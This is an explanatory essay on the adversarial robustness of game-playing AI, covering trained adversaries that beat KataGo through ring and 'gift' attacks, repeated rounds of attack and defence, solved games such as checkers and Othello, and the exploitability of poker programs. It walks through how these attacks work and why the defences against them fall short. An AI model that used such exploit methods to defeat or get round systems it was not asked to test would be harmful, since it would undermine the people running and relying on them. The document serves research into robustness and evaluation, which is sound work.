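All of these programs use a convolutional neural network, and David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks this explains the mistake. In each layer of such a network, a point receives information only from nearby points, so information from the far side of a group has to travel across it one layer at a time. Wu suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals along the stones. This counts each liberty once if the group is a line or has branches, but in a ring the totals can keep going around and count the same liberties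 repeatedly. The program would then treat a ring with very few liberties as if it had plenty.

The LessWrong post questions whether this is the full explanation, since KataGo can handle simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, so his theory predicts that KataGo can handle them. He had also edited positions so that the inner group stayed surrounded but the stones around it were no longer connected, and the misjudgement disappeared. He gave his explanation a probability of more than 70%.

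Wang and colleagues found evidence inside the network that is consistent with double counting. They compared a position containing a ring with one in which changing a single stone broke the ring. The network processed the two positions in much the same way until its 26th layer, where a few of its signals diverged sharply. This narrows down where the error arises, but doesn't show that double counting causes it.

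Self-play hadn't corrected the mistake because the positions that expose it are rare. Wu estimates that large rings in real danger come up naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. A counting method that fails only on those rings is almost always right, so training put little pressure on the program to learn a more complicated one.

### Are these programs superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that Pelrine's wins count like any others. A chess player might study Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer, find a refutation of one of his favourite openings and win with it, and nobody would say that the computer had beaten Carlsen. On this view, players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and a win counts the same wherever that knowledge came from.

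A commenter objected that this was misleading, because a large training run had found the strategy. If someone ran millions of queries on a perfect simulation of Carlsen to find a way to beat him, the commenter thought it would be borderline whether that person had really beaten Carlsen.

The simulation is a better comparison than ordinary preparation, because the adversary played about a million games against an exact copy of its opponent, which no human champion has ever faced. But Pelrine learned a plan that fits into a few sentences rather than memorizing those games. He had to adapt it to a different position each time, against programs the adversary had never trained on. That took real skill at Go, so it seems right to call the wins his.

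It is unclear whether people would have found the plan by themselves. They had found weaknesses in Go programs before. Many programs used to misread ladders, which are long forced chases across the board, and some made mistakes in a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger. Developers then added specific fixes. Rings are harder to discover by accident. If Wu's estimate is right, someone who played KataGo a thousand times would expect to see at most one dangerous ring, and would still have to realize that the program's mistake was repeatable. Somebody might have noticed eventually, but apparently nobody had in KataGo's years of public use.

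A program found the exploit first, so it would be wrong to conclude from the post's title that people, using only their own understanding of Go, had been a match for KataGo all along. This is still compatible with the narrower claim that strong amateurs could regularly beat top programs once the method was public.

The people closest to the programs still call them "superhuman", but with a qualification. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a reprint of a July 2024 article, Adam Gleave, who led the research, says his team had started to use "typically superhuman". Wu called the programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Wang and colleagues, by contrast, strengthened the description in their paper's title, from "Professional-Level" in an earlier version, which reported a lower win rate against KataGo with search, to "Superhuman" in the final one.

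Both sides accept the game results but disagree about whether calling a program "superhuman" implies anything about how it performs against opponents who have studied it. The label is still accurate for ordinary play, since a professional who has never heard of the cyclic attack should expect to lose to KataGo at 512 visits. If the label weren't limited to ordinary play, it would wrongly imply that Pelrine had no chance against the strongest bot on KGS.

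## Can training remove the weakness in Go programs?

KataGo misjudged rings, so David Wu began training it on more of them in December 2022, after the researchers disclosed the cyclic attack. He wrote board positions based on the adversary's strategy, and KataGo began 0.08% of its self-play games from these positions instead of an empty board. This gave it experience with endangered rings, which almost never appear in ordinary self-play. Players on Go servers kept finding other kinds of ring, which Wu added, and the share of games that began from his positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

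Training taught KataGo to beat the original adversary. By May 2023 it won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website. A 2022 version, also playing without search, had lost all 1,048 of its games against the same adversary.

The original adversary had learned to beat the 2022 network, however, so a harder test is to let it train again on the new one. This is called fine-tuning, because training continues from an existing program instead of starting from a random one. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a cyclic adversary against the May 2023 network, and Tseng and colleagues did the same for two later networks:

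| KataGo network | Training on rings | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Adversary's training, in GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | – | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | – | 3,378 |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% | 4,476 |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% | 3,671 |

Each figure depends on how well one particular adversary learned, and a better one might have won more often at any of these dates, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that KataGo became easier to beat as its training went on. The table does show some improvement over the 2022 network, which lost 82% of its games even when it searched a million visits per move.

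An attacker starting from nothing needs more computation than in 2022, but one who already has a working attack can update it with little. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 65% more computation than the original one. KataGo's own training computation had nearly doubled in the meantime, so the adversary's computation fell slightly as a share of KataGo's, from 10% to 9%. Most of the adversary's computation had gone into earlier versions. Adapting the 2023 version took only 293 more GPU-days, or 0.7% of the computation used to train KataGo.

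KataGo also failed the test of human robustness. The new rings are larger and more oblong than the old ones, but an amateur could defend against them in the same simple way, by capturing the group inside the ring before the ring is captured. That group has few liberties and cannot escape. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur would defend correctly almost every time.

### The gift attack

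The three later adversaries in the table were all trained from one that already attacked rings. To find a different attack, Tseng and colleagues took an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to attack rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The resulting adversary exploits a weakness that doesn't involve rings. It was trained with 6% as much computation as KataGo and won 91% of its games against the network at 512 visits, although the network is superhuman in ordinary play from about 64 visits.

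They call it the gift attack because KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. It depends on superko, a rule against repeating positions, which prevents games from going on forever. The steps are as follows:

1. KataGo places a stone next to one of its own, making a pair that the adversary can capture.
2. The adversary captures the pair with a single stone.
3. KataGo needs to capture that stone, but doing so would leave the board exactly as it was before the gift. The version of superko in use forbids this.
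4. A group of the adversary's stones that had been as good as dead comes back to life, which is a disaster for KataGo.

A person would connect the stones instead of offering them. KataGo's mistake is odd because the network's input includes a map of the moves that superko makes illegal, and offering the stones would gain nothing even without the rule.

Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, he guessed that the network had overgeneralized, since a network that ignores the rule is almost always right. The exact form of the rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The gift shape also comes up fairly often in real games, where the moves usually happen in a different order and the shape is harmless.

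People can copy some of the newer attacks, but in most of the published evidence they faced weak settings or needed many attempts. In March 2024, Kellin Pelrine beat the December 2023 network by hand when it used 1 visit per move. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes the technique as difficult for humans to learn and as requiring more precision when the network uses more visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

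With Wu's method, somebody has to find each kind of ring before KataGo can train on it. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the search by alternating between attack and defence. They started with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they first trained the network with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, stopping when its results levelled off. They then fine-tuned the adversary against the improved network until the adversary won most of its games at a set number of visits or reached its training limit.

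Each defence worked against the attack it was built for. With 256 visits, the network quickly learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time, and it kept beating the older ones. But it rarely won 100% of games, even against opponents that otherwise play Go very badly.

The last adversary still beat the final network in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training the adversary took 26% as much computation as training the network. It had learned to build rings around a very small inner group, which to a human is hardly different from the earlier attacks.

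New adversaries also did well, at least against moderate search. One started from the same early version as the gift attack and had no access to the networks from the intermediate rounds. It found a new kind of ring attack, in which it leaves many stones in atari (one move from capture) and gets the network to fill the last liberty of its own ring. After using 5% of the network's training computation, this atari adversary won 81% of games when the network searched with 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Another, fine-tuned from the original cyclic adversary, won 91% at 512 visits and also failed at high visit counts.

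The adversaries trained against the fifth, sixth and eighth networks did fairly poorly, which made those networks look much safer. But the ninth adversary beat all three, even at high visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training and that these three were no more robust than the last network. Anyone who reports that a program has withstood a trained adversary needs to rule out that the adversary got stuck in this way.

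The defence also made the program weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, it lost 66% of games to the undefended network it started from, a difference of about 115 points by the Elo formula. It would still be far stronger than any human. A program can in principle be both strong and robust, as a perfect player would be, but a network that plays 18% of its training games against a bizarre opponent has fewer left for learning normal Go. This helps explain why Wu kept the share of such games in KataGo's official training so small.

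### Which mistakes does more search correct?

The win rates at different settings make it possible to estimate inference-compute robustness, meaning how well extra search helps a program against its attacker. By the Elo formula, a win rate of *p* corresponds to a rating difference of

$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The May 2024 network won 25% of its games against the new cyclic adversary at 4,096 visits and 44% at 65,536. These rates correspond to −191 and −42, a gain of 149 points. Going from 4,096 to 65,536 takes four doublings, so each was worth about 37 points. The same calculation for the other programs gives:

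| Defending network | Attack | Visits | Network's win rate | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 to 10 million | 3% to 28% | 39 |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 to 65,536 | 35% to 73% | 70 |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 to 65,536 | 25% to 44% | 37 |
| After nine rounds | Last round's cyclic | 4,096 to 65,536 | 41% to 58% | 30 |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 512 to 4,096 | 19% to 96% | 268 |

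In ordinary play, doubling the visits is worth about 240 points at low visit counts and perhaps 150 at high ones. Against most of the cyclic attacks, extra search helped only a fifth to a quarter as much, and the two defended networks in the third and fourth rows gained no more from it than the undefended one. The exception is the atari attack, where extra search corrected the mistake at least as fast as it normally improves play. These are rough estimates from rounded win rates, and the figure for 10 million visits comes from only 50 games.

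The gift attack also weakens fairly quickly as search increases. Gwern Branwen suggested in a comment that the new attacks might work by delaying the disaster until it was too far ahead for the network to detect. Wu replied that the gift involves no such delay. It is a blind spot two or three moves deep, so search finds it more easily than it finds the capture of a ring.

### Is the type of network to blame?

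Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between nearby points. Before these experiments, the leading explanation for the weakness was Wu's suggestion that such a network counts the same liberties repeatedly around a ring. If convolution causes the problem, a different kind of network shouldn't have it.

Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which a single layer can pass information between any two points on the board. The program learned only from games against itself, so it couldn't inherit flaws from a convolutional program. It was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search, but at 32,768 visits it reached about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

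The transformer had the weakness too. At 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of its games to a cyclic adversary fine-tuned against it. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% to the original adversary, which beginners can beat and which had never trained against the transformer. It also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11, where information has a shorter distance to travel. Branwen, who had suspected that convolutions caused the weakness, wrote that he seemed to have been wrong.

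We can learn little from these results about how much computation it takes to attack a transformer. The adversary's training, including the training it inherited, took 4.7 times as much computation as the transformer's. But the transformer was trained for only 563 GPU-days, less than 3% of the computation used to train the June 2022 KataGo network, and Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better. The experiment does show, however, that a program can have the weakness without using convolutions.

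KataGo was already a partial exception to the theory. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that AlphaZero's network processed the board purely locally. One of his first improvements was to let KataGo's network combine information from the whole board within a single layer. This made KataGo much stronger, but it remained vulnerable to the cyclic attack.

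The type of network still seems to make some difference. In *ResTNet*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared a ten-block convolutional network with a hybrid in which three of the ten blocks were transformer blocks. They trained both on a million games between strong human amateurs, then had each play 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of its games and the hybrid lost 23.91%.

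That is a large improvement, but it is against a fixed adversary, and KataGo's experience shows that such gains can mean little once an adversary is allowed to adapt. The hybrid also didn't evaluate rings very well. Wu and colleagues had both networks predict who would own each point at the end of the game, with 1 for Black and −1 for White. A network that answered 0 everywhere would have a mean squared error of 1. The convolutional network's error was 2.58, so its predictions were often confidently wrong. The hybrid's was 1.07, about as bad as answering 0 everywhere.

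### Self-play and rules of thumb

Convolution has been ruled out as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause, because a program that only plays itself can learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails badly in others.

The *ResTNet* experiment complicates this explanation, although its purpose was different. Its convolutional network learned from human games, without any self-play, and still lost most of its games from the ring positions. Self-play therefore isn't necessary for the weakness. Large rings in danger are presumably very rare in both human and self-play games, so neither gives a network much practice at judging them.

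Wu now attributes the weakness to this rarity and to a rule of thumb that fails on rings. A group needs two eyes, or enclosed empty points, to be permanently safe, and some apparent eyes are false because the opponent can eventually force the owner to fill them in. The rule of thumb is that an eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. But when a group loops back on itself and is connected through both eyes, a shape Go players call a two-headed dragon, two eyes that look false can keep it alive.

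People often misjudge a two-headed dragon at first too, but usually understand it once someone explains it. A network can't learn from an explanation in this way. Wu thinks the network applies what it has learned about ordinary groups to rings, and needs a great many examples to learn where this goes wrong.

This would explain why the defences stop one attack but not the next. Ring positions vary in the size of the ring, whether it has an eye of its own, whether the group inside is alive, how many liberties each group has, and whether there is another ring inside the first. Wu suggests that, out of the enormous number of combinations, an adversary finds one or two that work, somewhat by chance, and its training doesn't push it to find others. Training against that adversary then corrects only those few cases. The nine-round experiment fits this account well, because the network trained on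 many rings, but only the kinds that its nine opponents happened to use.

On this view, a network might become safe if it trained on enough different attacks. The main obstacle is the computation needed to produce them. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the network to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend looking for ways to generate attacks with less computation, or training against a varied population of opponents from the start. They did not test either approach. Wu is less hopeful about adding examples, because even ordinary capturing races have too many special cases to cover.

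### KataGo since 2024

Go Magic published the interview with Wu in March 2026, without saying when it took place. In it, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he thinks the underlying problem is unsolved, because some large ring with an unusual combination of features will still defeat the network. Wu knows the program best, but this is his informed opinion rather than a new test result. The newest KataGo network with published results against a trained adversary seems to be from May 2024.

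Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul in July 2026, in the latest public test against a person. He had a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He lost the first game, then won by 4.5 and 11.5 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts would have counted even one win as a success, and that some analysts had thought a human might need six stones.

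Shin had studied KataGo for months, much as someone planning an adversarial attack would. But the moves that newspapers describe were mostly good ordinary Go, and neither report mentions a ring. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, KataGo opened the second game with a long and complicated standard sequence, and Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error. This settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. He later cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two and won the fight that followed.

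Shin noticed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, which helps an opponent with a head start. But he said he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with two stones, and three games are too few to show whether he could. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about 22% of the time.

Trained adversaries without a handicap have done about as well against KataGo as Shin did with one. In Shin's match, KataGo could reportedly examine 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds per move, which is probably between the two settings at which the May 2024 network lost 75% and 56% of its games to the cyclic adversary. The match is therefore good evidence of how far KataGo is ahead of the best human in ordinary play, but very little evidence of whether its weakness with rings is gone.

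Since that May 2024 test, KataGo has also added transformer networks, which might affect this weakness. Version 1.16.5 introduced experimental support for training them, and in the summer of 2026 the project released transformer networks for general use. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. In the earlier experiments, the hybrid network resisted the old attack better, but the pure transformer lost to a new one, so KataGo's transformers may or may not handle rings better. No one appears to have published a test of a cyclic attack on them.

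## Which programs cannot be exploited at all?

For a few games, researchers have produced programs with no weakness for an opponent to find. They did this by solving the game, which means proving what happens when both sides play perfectly. There are three standard levels of solution:

- **Ultra-weak:** researchers know the result of perfect play from the starting position, but may not know a strategy that achieves it.
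- **Weak:** they also have a strategy that achieves this result from the starting position, whatever the opponent does.
- **Strong:** they know the result, and how to achieve it, from every position that can arise.

In the board game Hex, we can prove that the first player has a winning strategy without finding it, and on large boards nobody knows what it is. Two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. A draw is impossible, so one of them must have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Both players would then win, which is a contradiction, so the winning strategy must belong to the first player.

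A weak solution is enough to make a program unexploitable. It has an answer to every legal reply, so even years of studying the program won't help an opponent find a reply that it doesn't cover. If the game is a draw with perfect play, the program never loses.

### Checkers

Checkers is the most famous game that researchers have solved after a long contest between people and a program. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) describes the contest and the proof. The researchers' program, Chinook, dates from 1989 and qualified to play for the world championship in 1990. The champion, Marion Tinsley, had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. He narrowly beat Chinook in 1992, but illness forced him to withdraw partway through a rematch in 1994, and he died eight months later.

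By 1996 Chinook was superhuman in ordinary play, much stronger than every living player, but nobody could say whether it would have beaten Tinsley. Schaeffer wanted a proof partly to settle this, since a perfect program would never make the losing mistakes that Tinsley occasionally made.

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, far too many to examine one by one, so the researchers worked forward from the start of the game and backward from its end.

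They worked backward, finding the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten. A capture always leads to a position with fewer pieces, whose result they already knew. The finished database held 39 trillion positions. It was especially useful because checkers players must capture whenever they can, so most games soon get down to ten pieces.

A program worked forward from the starting position, keeping a tree of moves and choosing which positions to examine next. Chinook searched each one for about 15 seconds. If that didn't settle the result, a second program, designed for proofs, searched for another 100 seconds. At first, the tree program counted a position as a win if Chinook rated it highly enough. Once it had a proof on that assumption, it raised the required rating and proved the positions that now fell short, repeating this until the proof no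 longer depended on Chinook's ratings.

The proof could leave out most of the game tree. To show that a player can at least draw, the proof must include only one good move for that player at each turn, but all of the opponent's replies. For example, one of White's replies to the opening move 9–13 leads to a draw, which is enough to prove that Black can't force a win with 9–13. To prove that Black can still draw after 9–13, the researchers had to check White's other six replies. They needed only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings, and the forward search covered about 10¹⁴ positions, or one in five million of the game's positions.

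The result was a draw, as grandmasters had expected for decades. Other people have verified important parts of the computation. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that an error in one position deep in the tree would almost certainly not change the final result. This argument is more reassuring about isolated hardware faults than about a programming bug, which could repeat the same error in many places. Checks by separate programs protect better against bugs.

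### Is Othello solved?

Othello has about 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, announced a weak solution in which perfect play leads to a draw.

Takizawa started with the roughly three million positions that can arise after ten moves, counting mirror images as one. He used Edax, a strong Othello program, to estimate their results, then selected 2,587 positions that would together prove a draw if the estimates were right. To check the estimates, he looked 14 moves further ahead, which produced about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and had Edax search those to the end of the game. Edax examined about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in all.

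Takizawa says the result barely qualifies as a weak solution, which requires that the strategy run on reasonable resources. His program looks up its early moves in a table but relies on Edax for the last 36 squares, and some of those searches take a lot of computation.

In November 2023, the blog post *Othello. Solved* noted that nobody had yet refereed or independently verified the work. In *Othello is solved (weakly)*, a forum thread from the same month, one participant worried that Takizawa's changes to Edax might let it skip moves that mattered. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, inspected the modified code and approved it, explaining that the change affects the search's speed but not its correctness. He had also tested the original Edax on thousands of positions.

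Delorme's inspection makes an error less likely, but he didn't repeat the computation. No refereed version or independent rerun seems to have appeared since. The claim is credible and agrees with what expert players expected, but the evidence for it is weaker than for checkers.

### Not losing is different from punishing mistakes

A weak solution doesn't guarantee that a program will take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. If an opponent blunders in checkers, Schaeffer and colleagues' proof may not show how to win, because it only had to establish a draw. Takizawa gives the same warning about his Othello program. An optimal player, as defined earlier, never turns a win into a draw, so a program could be unbeatable without being optimal.

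*Semi-Strongly solved* (Takizawa, 2024) later proposed a level between weak and strong to close this gap. This level requires perfect play in every position that can arise while at least one player has made no mistakes. The program can then exploit any mistake its opponent makes, but nobody has to analyse positions that arise only after both players have made mistakes. Takizawa solved Othello at this level on a 6×6 board. An attempt just to list every position that can arise on the same board ran out of storage after more than four trillion positions.

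Even a strong solution doesn't distinguish between moves that preserve a draw. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) looks for strategies that also increase the chance of beating a fallible opponent. In many drawn positions in that game, a single mistake would cause one player to lose.

### Why a perfect poker player has to randomise

A perfect checkers player can make the same move every time a position comes up, but a poker player that predictable would reveal his private cards.

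Suppose there is one chip in the pot and Alice is equally likely to have a winning hand or a losing one. She knows which it is, but Bob doesn't. Alice can bet one more chip, and Bob can either fold, giving her the pot, or call, in which case the better hand wins everything. If she doesn't bet, the better hand takes the pot. She always bets her winning hands, so her only decision is how often to bluff with a losing one. Her average gain per hand, counting the pot as a gain, is:

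| Alice's losing hands | Bob always folds | Bob always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Bluffs half the time | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always bluffs | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If Alice bluffs half the time, she averages 0.75 whatever Bob does. If she never bluffs, Bob can limit her to 0.50 by folding, so never bluffing has an exploitability of 0.25. Bob also has to randomise. If he calls half the time, Alice averages 0.75 whatever she does.

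These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium has the same average result. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least that result on average against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy exactly. The player can still lose individual hands, or a whole evening's play, through bad luck.

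The table also shows that Alice gives up possible winnings for this safety. If Bob always calls, Alice can average 1.00 by never bluffing, a third more than the equilibrium strategy earns. But if Bob notices and starts folding, her average drops to 0.50.

### Limit hold'em and a lifetime of play

In January 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta announced that they had "essentially weakly solved" heads-up limit Texas hold'em. "Heads-up" means two players, and "limit" means that the rules fix the size of each bet. Players combine two private cards with up to five shared ones. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) explains the method and reports further tests of the researchers' program, Cepheus.

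Cepheus learned by self-play, using the algorithm CFR+. At each decision point, CFR+ records how much better each action would have done than the strategy it was following, an amount called regret. It then chooses actions in proportion to their accumulated regret. If an action's total falls below zero, CFR+ resets it to zero, so that CFR+ can quickly start choosing the action again if it becomes useful later. The computation made 1,579 passes through the whole game and ran for 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores.

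Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb), where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand. Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb, so the best possible opponent would gain less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand.

Bowling and colleagues call a game essentially solved if a human lifetime of play couldn't reliably distinguish the program from a perfect one. They imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years:

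$$200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70 = 61{,}320{,}000 \text{ hands}$$

The result of one hand typically varies by about 5 big blinds (its standard deviation). Over *n* hands, the uncertainty in the average shrinks by a factor of √*n*. For 95% confidence that the program is losing on average, the average loss must be at least 1.64 times this uncertainty:

$$1.64 \times \frac{5}{\sqrt{61{,}320{,}000}} \approx 0.00105 \text{ big blinds} = 1.05 \text{ mbb}$$

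The researchers rounded this to 1 mbb, and Cepheus is just below that. Even an opponent who perfectly played the best possible counter-strategy for 70 years would have about a 6% chance of finishing behind.

### A winning record can hide a large weakness

Cepheus also made it possible to compare two measures of older limit hold'em programs. One is how much they lose to a nearly perfect player, and the other is how much they lose to the opponent that exploits them best. All but the last of these programs came before Cepheus:

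| Program | Loss to Cepheus (mbb) | Loss to best possible opponent (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 267 |
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37 |
| Cepheus | 0 | 0.986 |

Polaris narrowly beat professionals in a 2008 match, yet the best possible opponent would have won 235 mbb a hand from it. A professional typically hopes to win about 50 from a weaker player. The 2009 version of Hyperborean did better against Cepheus than the 2008 version, but its exploitability rose from 267 to 441 mbb a hand. Someone who looked only at match results would have wrongly concluded that the program had become harder to exploit.

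The same figures show that an unexploitable player can win far less than the maximum possible. Against Hyperborean 2009, Cepheus won less than a twentieth of what the best possible opponent would have won.

Cepheus still beats people, because they make plenty of mistakes without being led into them. Visitors to its website played over 3.5 million hands against it and lost an average of 170 mbb a hand. Bowling and colleagues took the 821 players with at least 500 hands, ranked them on half of their hands, and measured their results on the other half, so that lucky players wouldn't look skilled. The best fifth still lost 87 mbb a hand. The players were volunteers, so the test doesn't show how Cepheus would do against top professionals, but its low exploitability limits what even they could gain.

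### No-limit hold'em

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips. The two-player version used in computer competitions has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁴ in the limit game. By 2016, the best programs played it by solving a much smaller version. They grouped similar hands, allowed only a few bet sizes, and treated any other bet as one of those.

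*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a simple test for such programs, called local best response. The tester knows the program's strategy, so after each action it can calculate how likely the program is to hold each of the 1,326 possible hands. It then picks the action with the highest expected gain, assuming that nobody will bet again. This assumption is crude, but the tester is still playing legal poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

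All four competition programs, from 2013 to 2016, lost more than 3,180 mbb a hand to the tester. A player who folds every hand loses only 750. Yet in the 2016 competition, less than 24 mbb a hand separated the top three programs in their matches with one another. Lisý and Bowling tested two of those three, Slumbot and Act1. Slumbot beat Act1 head to head but was more exploitable.

Most of the losses didn't depend on unusual bets. The tester won thousands of mbb from both programs using only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets. The programs' simplified games almost always included those options, so the main cause of the losses was the way the programs grouped hands.

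A program can beat the tester and still be exploitable. Lisý and Bowling also tried a program that treated every hand separately but considered only those few betting options. When the tester had the same options, it lost 536 mbb a hand, although the best possible opponent with those options would have won 90. When the tester could choose from 56 bet sizes, the tester won 2,403 mbb a hand.

A month after this paper, the program Libratus beat four professionals who specialized in heads-up no-limit hold'em. They played 120,000 hands over 20 days in January 2017, and Libratus won by 147 mbb a hand. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built it at Carnegie Mellon University. Like earlier programs, it began with a strategy for a simplified game, but in the later part of each hand it calculated a more detailed strategy for the situation it had reached.

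The match included a good deal of adversarial play. The professionals compared notes in the evenings and tried bet sizes they thought Libratus handled badly. Overnight, Libratus calculated responses to the bet sizes they had used most often that were missing from its original strategy, so a gap they found one day could be gone a day or two later.

Libratus is one of the stronger candidates for dominance under adversarial play by people, because four experts with 20 days and a strong incentive to find a weakness lost to it by a wide margin. But the program kept changing during the match, so the result doesn't show how a fixed version would have done against them. The result also doesn't put a limit on Libratus's exploitability. Polaris had also beaten professionals, though much more narrowly, and turned out to be highly exploitable.

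### Stratego and other games too large to solve

Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identities of their opponent's pieces, has about 10⁵³⁵ possible states. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, a program that learned by self-play and used no search. Its training method aims for a Nash equilibrium and adds a term to the reward to keep self-play from cycling through the same strategies.

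According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, the Stratego program DeepNash ranked third among players on Gravon, an online games platform, and won nearly every match against other programs. That is expert-level play, but not superhuman. In 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues announced a Stratego program, trained for a few thousand dollars, that they described as vastly superhuman.

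A training method designed to reach equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the finished program is close to it. Stratego is far too large for anyone to calculate the program's exploitability, and if a trained adversary failed to exploit the program, that would be only weak evidence that no adversary could.

The same uncertainty applies to a newer program for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that the program beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. It also came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder. This is good evidence that it is superhuman in ordinary play. But it lost about a quarter of its games against one of those players, and we can't tell from the scores whether there was no reliable way to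 beat it or he just hadn't found one.

### Where the guarantee stops

Even a proven guarantee applies only to the exact game that researchers solved. Tournament checkers usually begins with three randomly chosen moves. Schaeffer and colleagues proved their result from the normal starting position, and for some of the 19 openings they analyzed, they showed only that Black can't win. A program could therefore be unbeatable from the normal position without being proven unbeatable from every tournament opening.

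The checkers program might also run out of time in a fast game, even though its proof is correct. The researchers stored only the top of the proof, so when a game goes beyond it, the program has to recalculate the rest, which takes about two minutes per search.

In poker, the guarantee of at least breaking even also depends on players taking turns as dealer. Bowling and colleagues proved that the dealer in limit hold'em gains between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb a hand under perfect play, so a perfect player who never dealt would lose over time to another perfect player.

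The most important restriction is the number of players. In three-player poker, two players can help each other, for example by folding whenever they would otherwise compete for a pot. The third can then lose money on average even while following an equilibrium strategy. This can happen even if nobody cooperates, because an equilibrium only ensures that no player gains by changing strategy alone. One opponent's mistake may benefit the other opponent and cost the third player money, even if the third player did nothing wrong.

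## Were the StarCraft and Dota matches fair tests?

Nobody has solved StarCraft II or Dota 2, so claims about how well programs play them rest on matches against people. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. In Dota 2, two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, fight to destroy a particular building in the other team's base. Both games run in real time and hide much of the map from each side. In 2019 DeepMind and OpenAI announced that their programs, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, had beaten professionals, but many players complained that the matches weren't fair.

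### Seven kinds of fairness

Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, list seven ways in which a contest between a person and a program can be unequal:

| Dimension | What the two sides would need to share |
|---|---|
| Input | The same view of the game, such as a screen instead of a list of every unit |
| Output | The same ways of acting, with the same speed and precision |
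| Experience | The same amount of time spent playing |
| Knowledge | The same information from other sources, such as opening books or an opponent's past games |
| Compute | The same computing power, however one measures that in a brain |
| Psychological | The same exposure to fear, fatigue and pressure |
| Common sense | The same knowledge of the world, such as that dragons are usually dangerous |

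Contests between people usually regulate input and output, for example through weight classes and bans on certain drugs. Other differences count as part of a player's skill. People praise a human champion for knowing more or staying calm, but may call it unfair when a machine has the same advantage.

In board games, it hardly matters how a player sees the board or physically makes a move. AlphaGo needed a person to place its stones, but a robotic arm wouldn't have made it a better Go player. In video games like StarCraft and Dota, seeing more and acting faster can decide the result.

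The list leaves out changes to the game itself, which Canaan and colleagues discuss separately. They cite a principle from robot soccer that a match should preserve the essence of the game, so that if the robots won, most people would agree they had won at soccer and not at something that looks like it.

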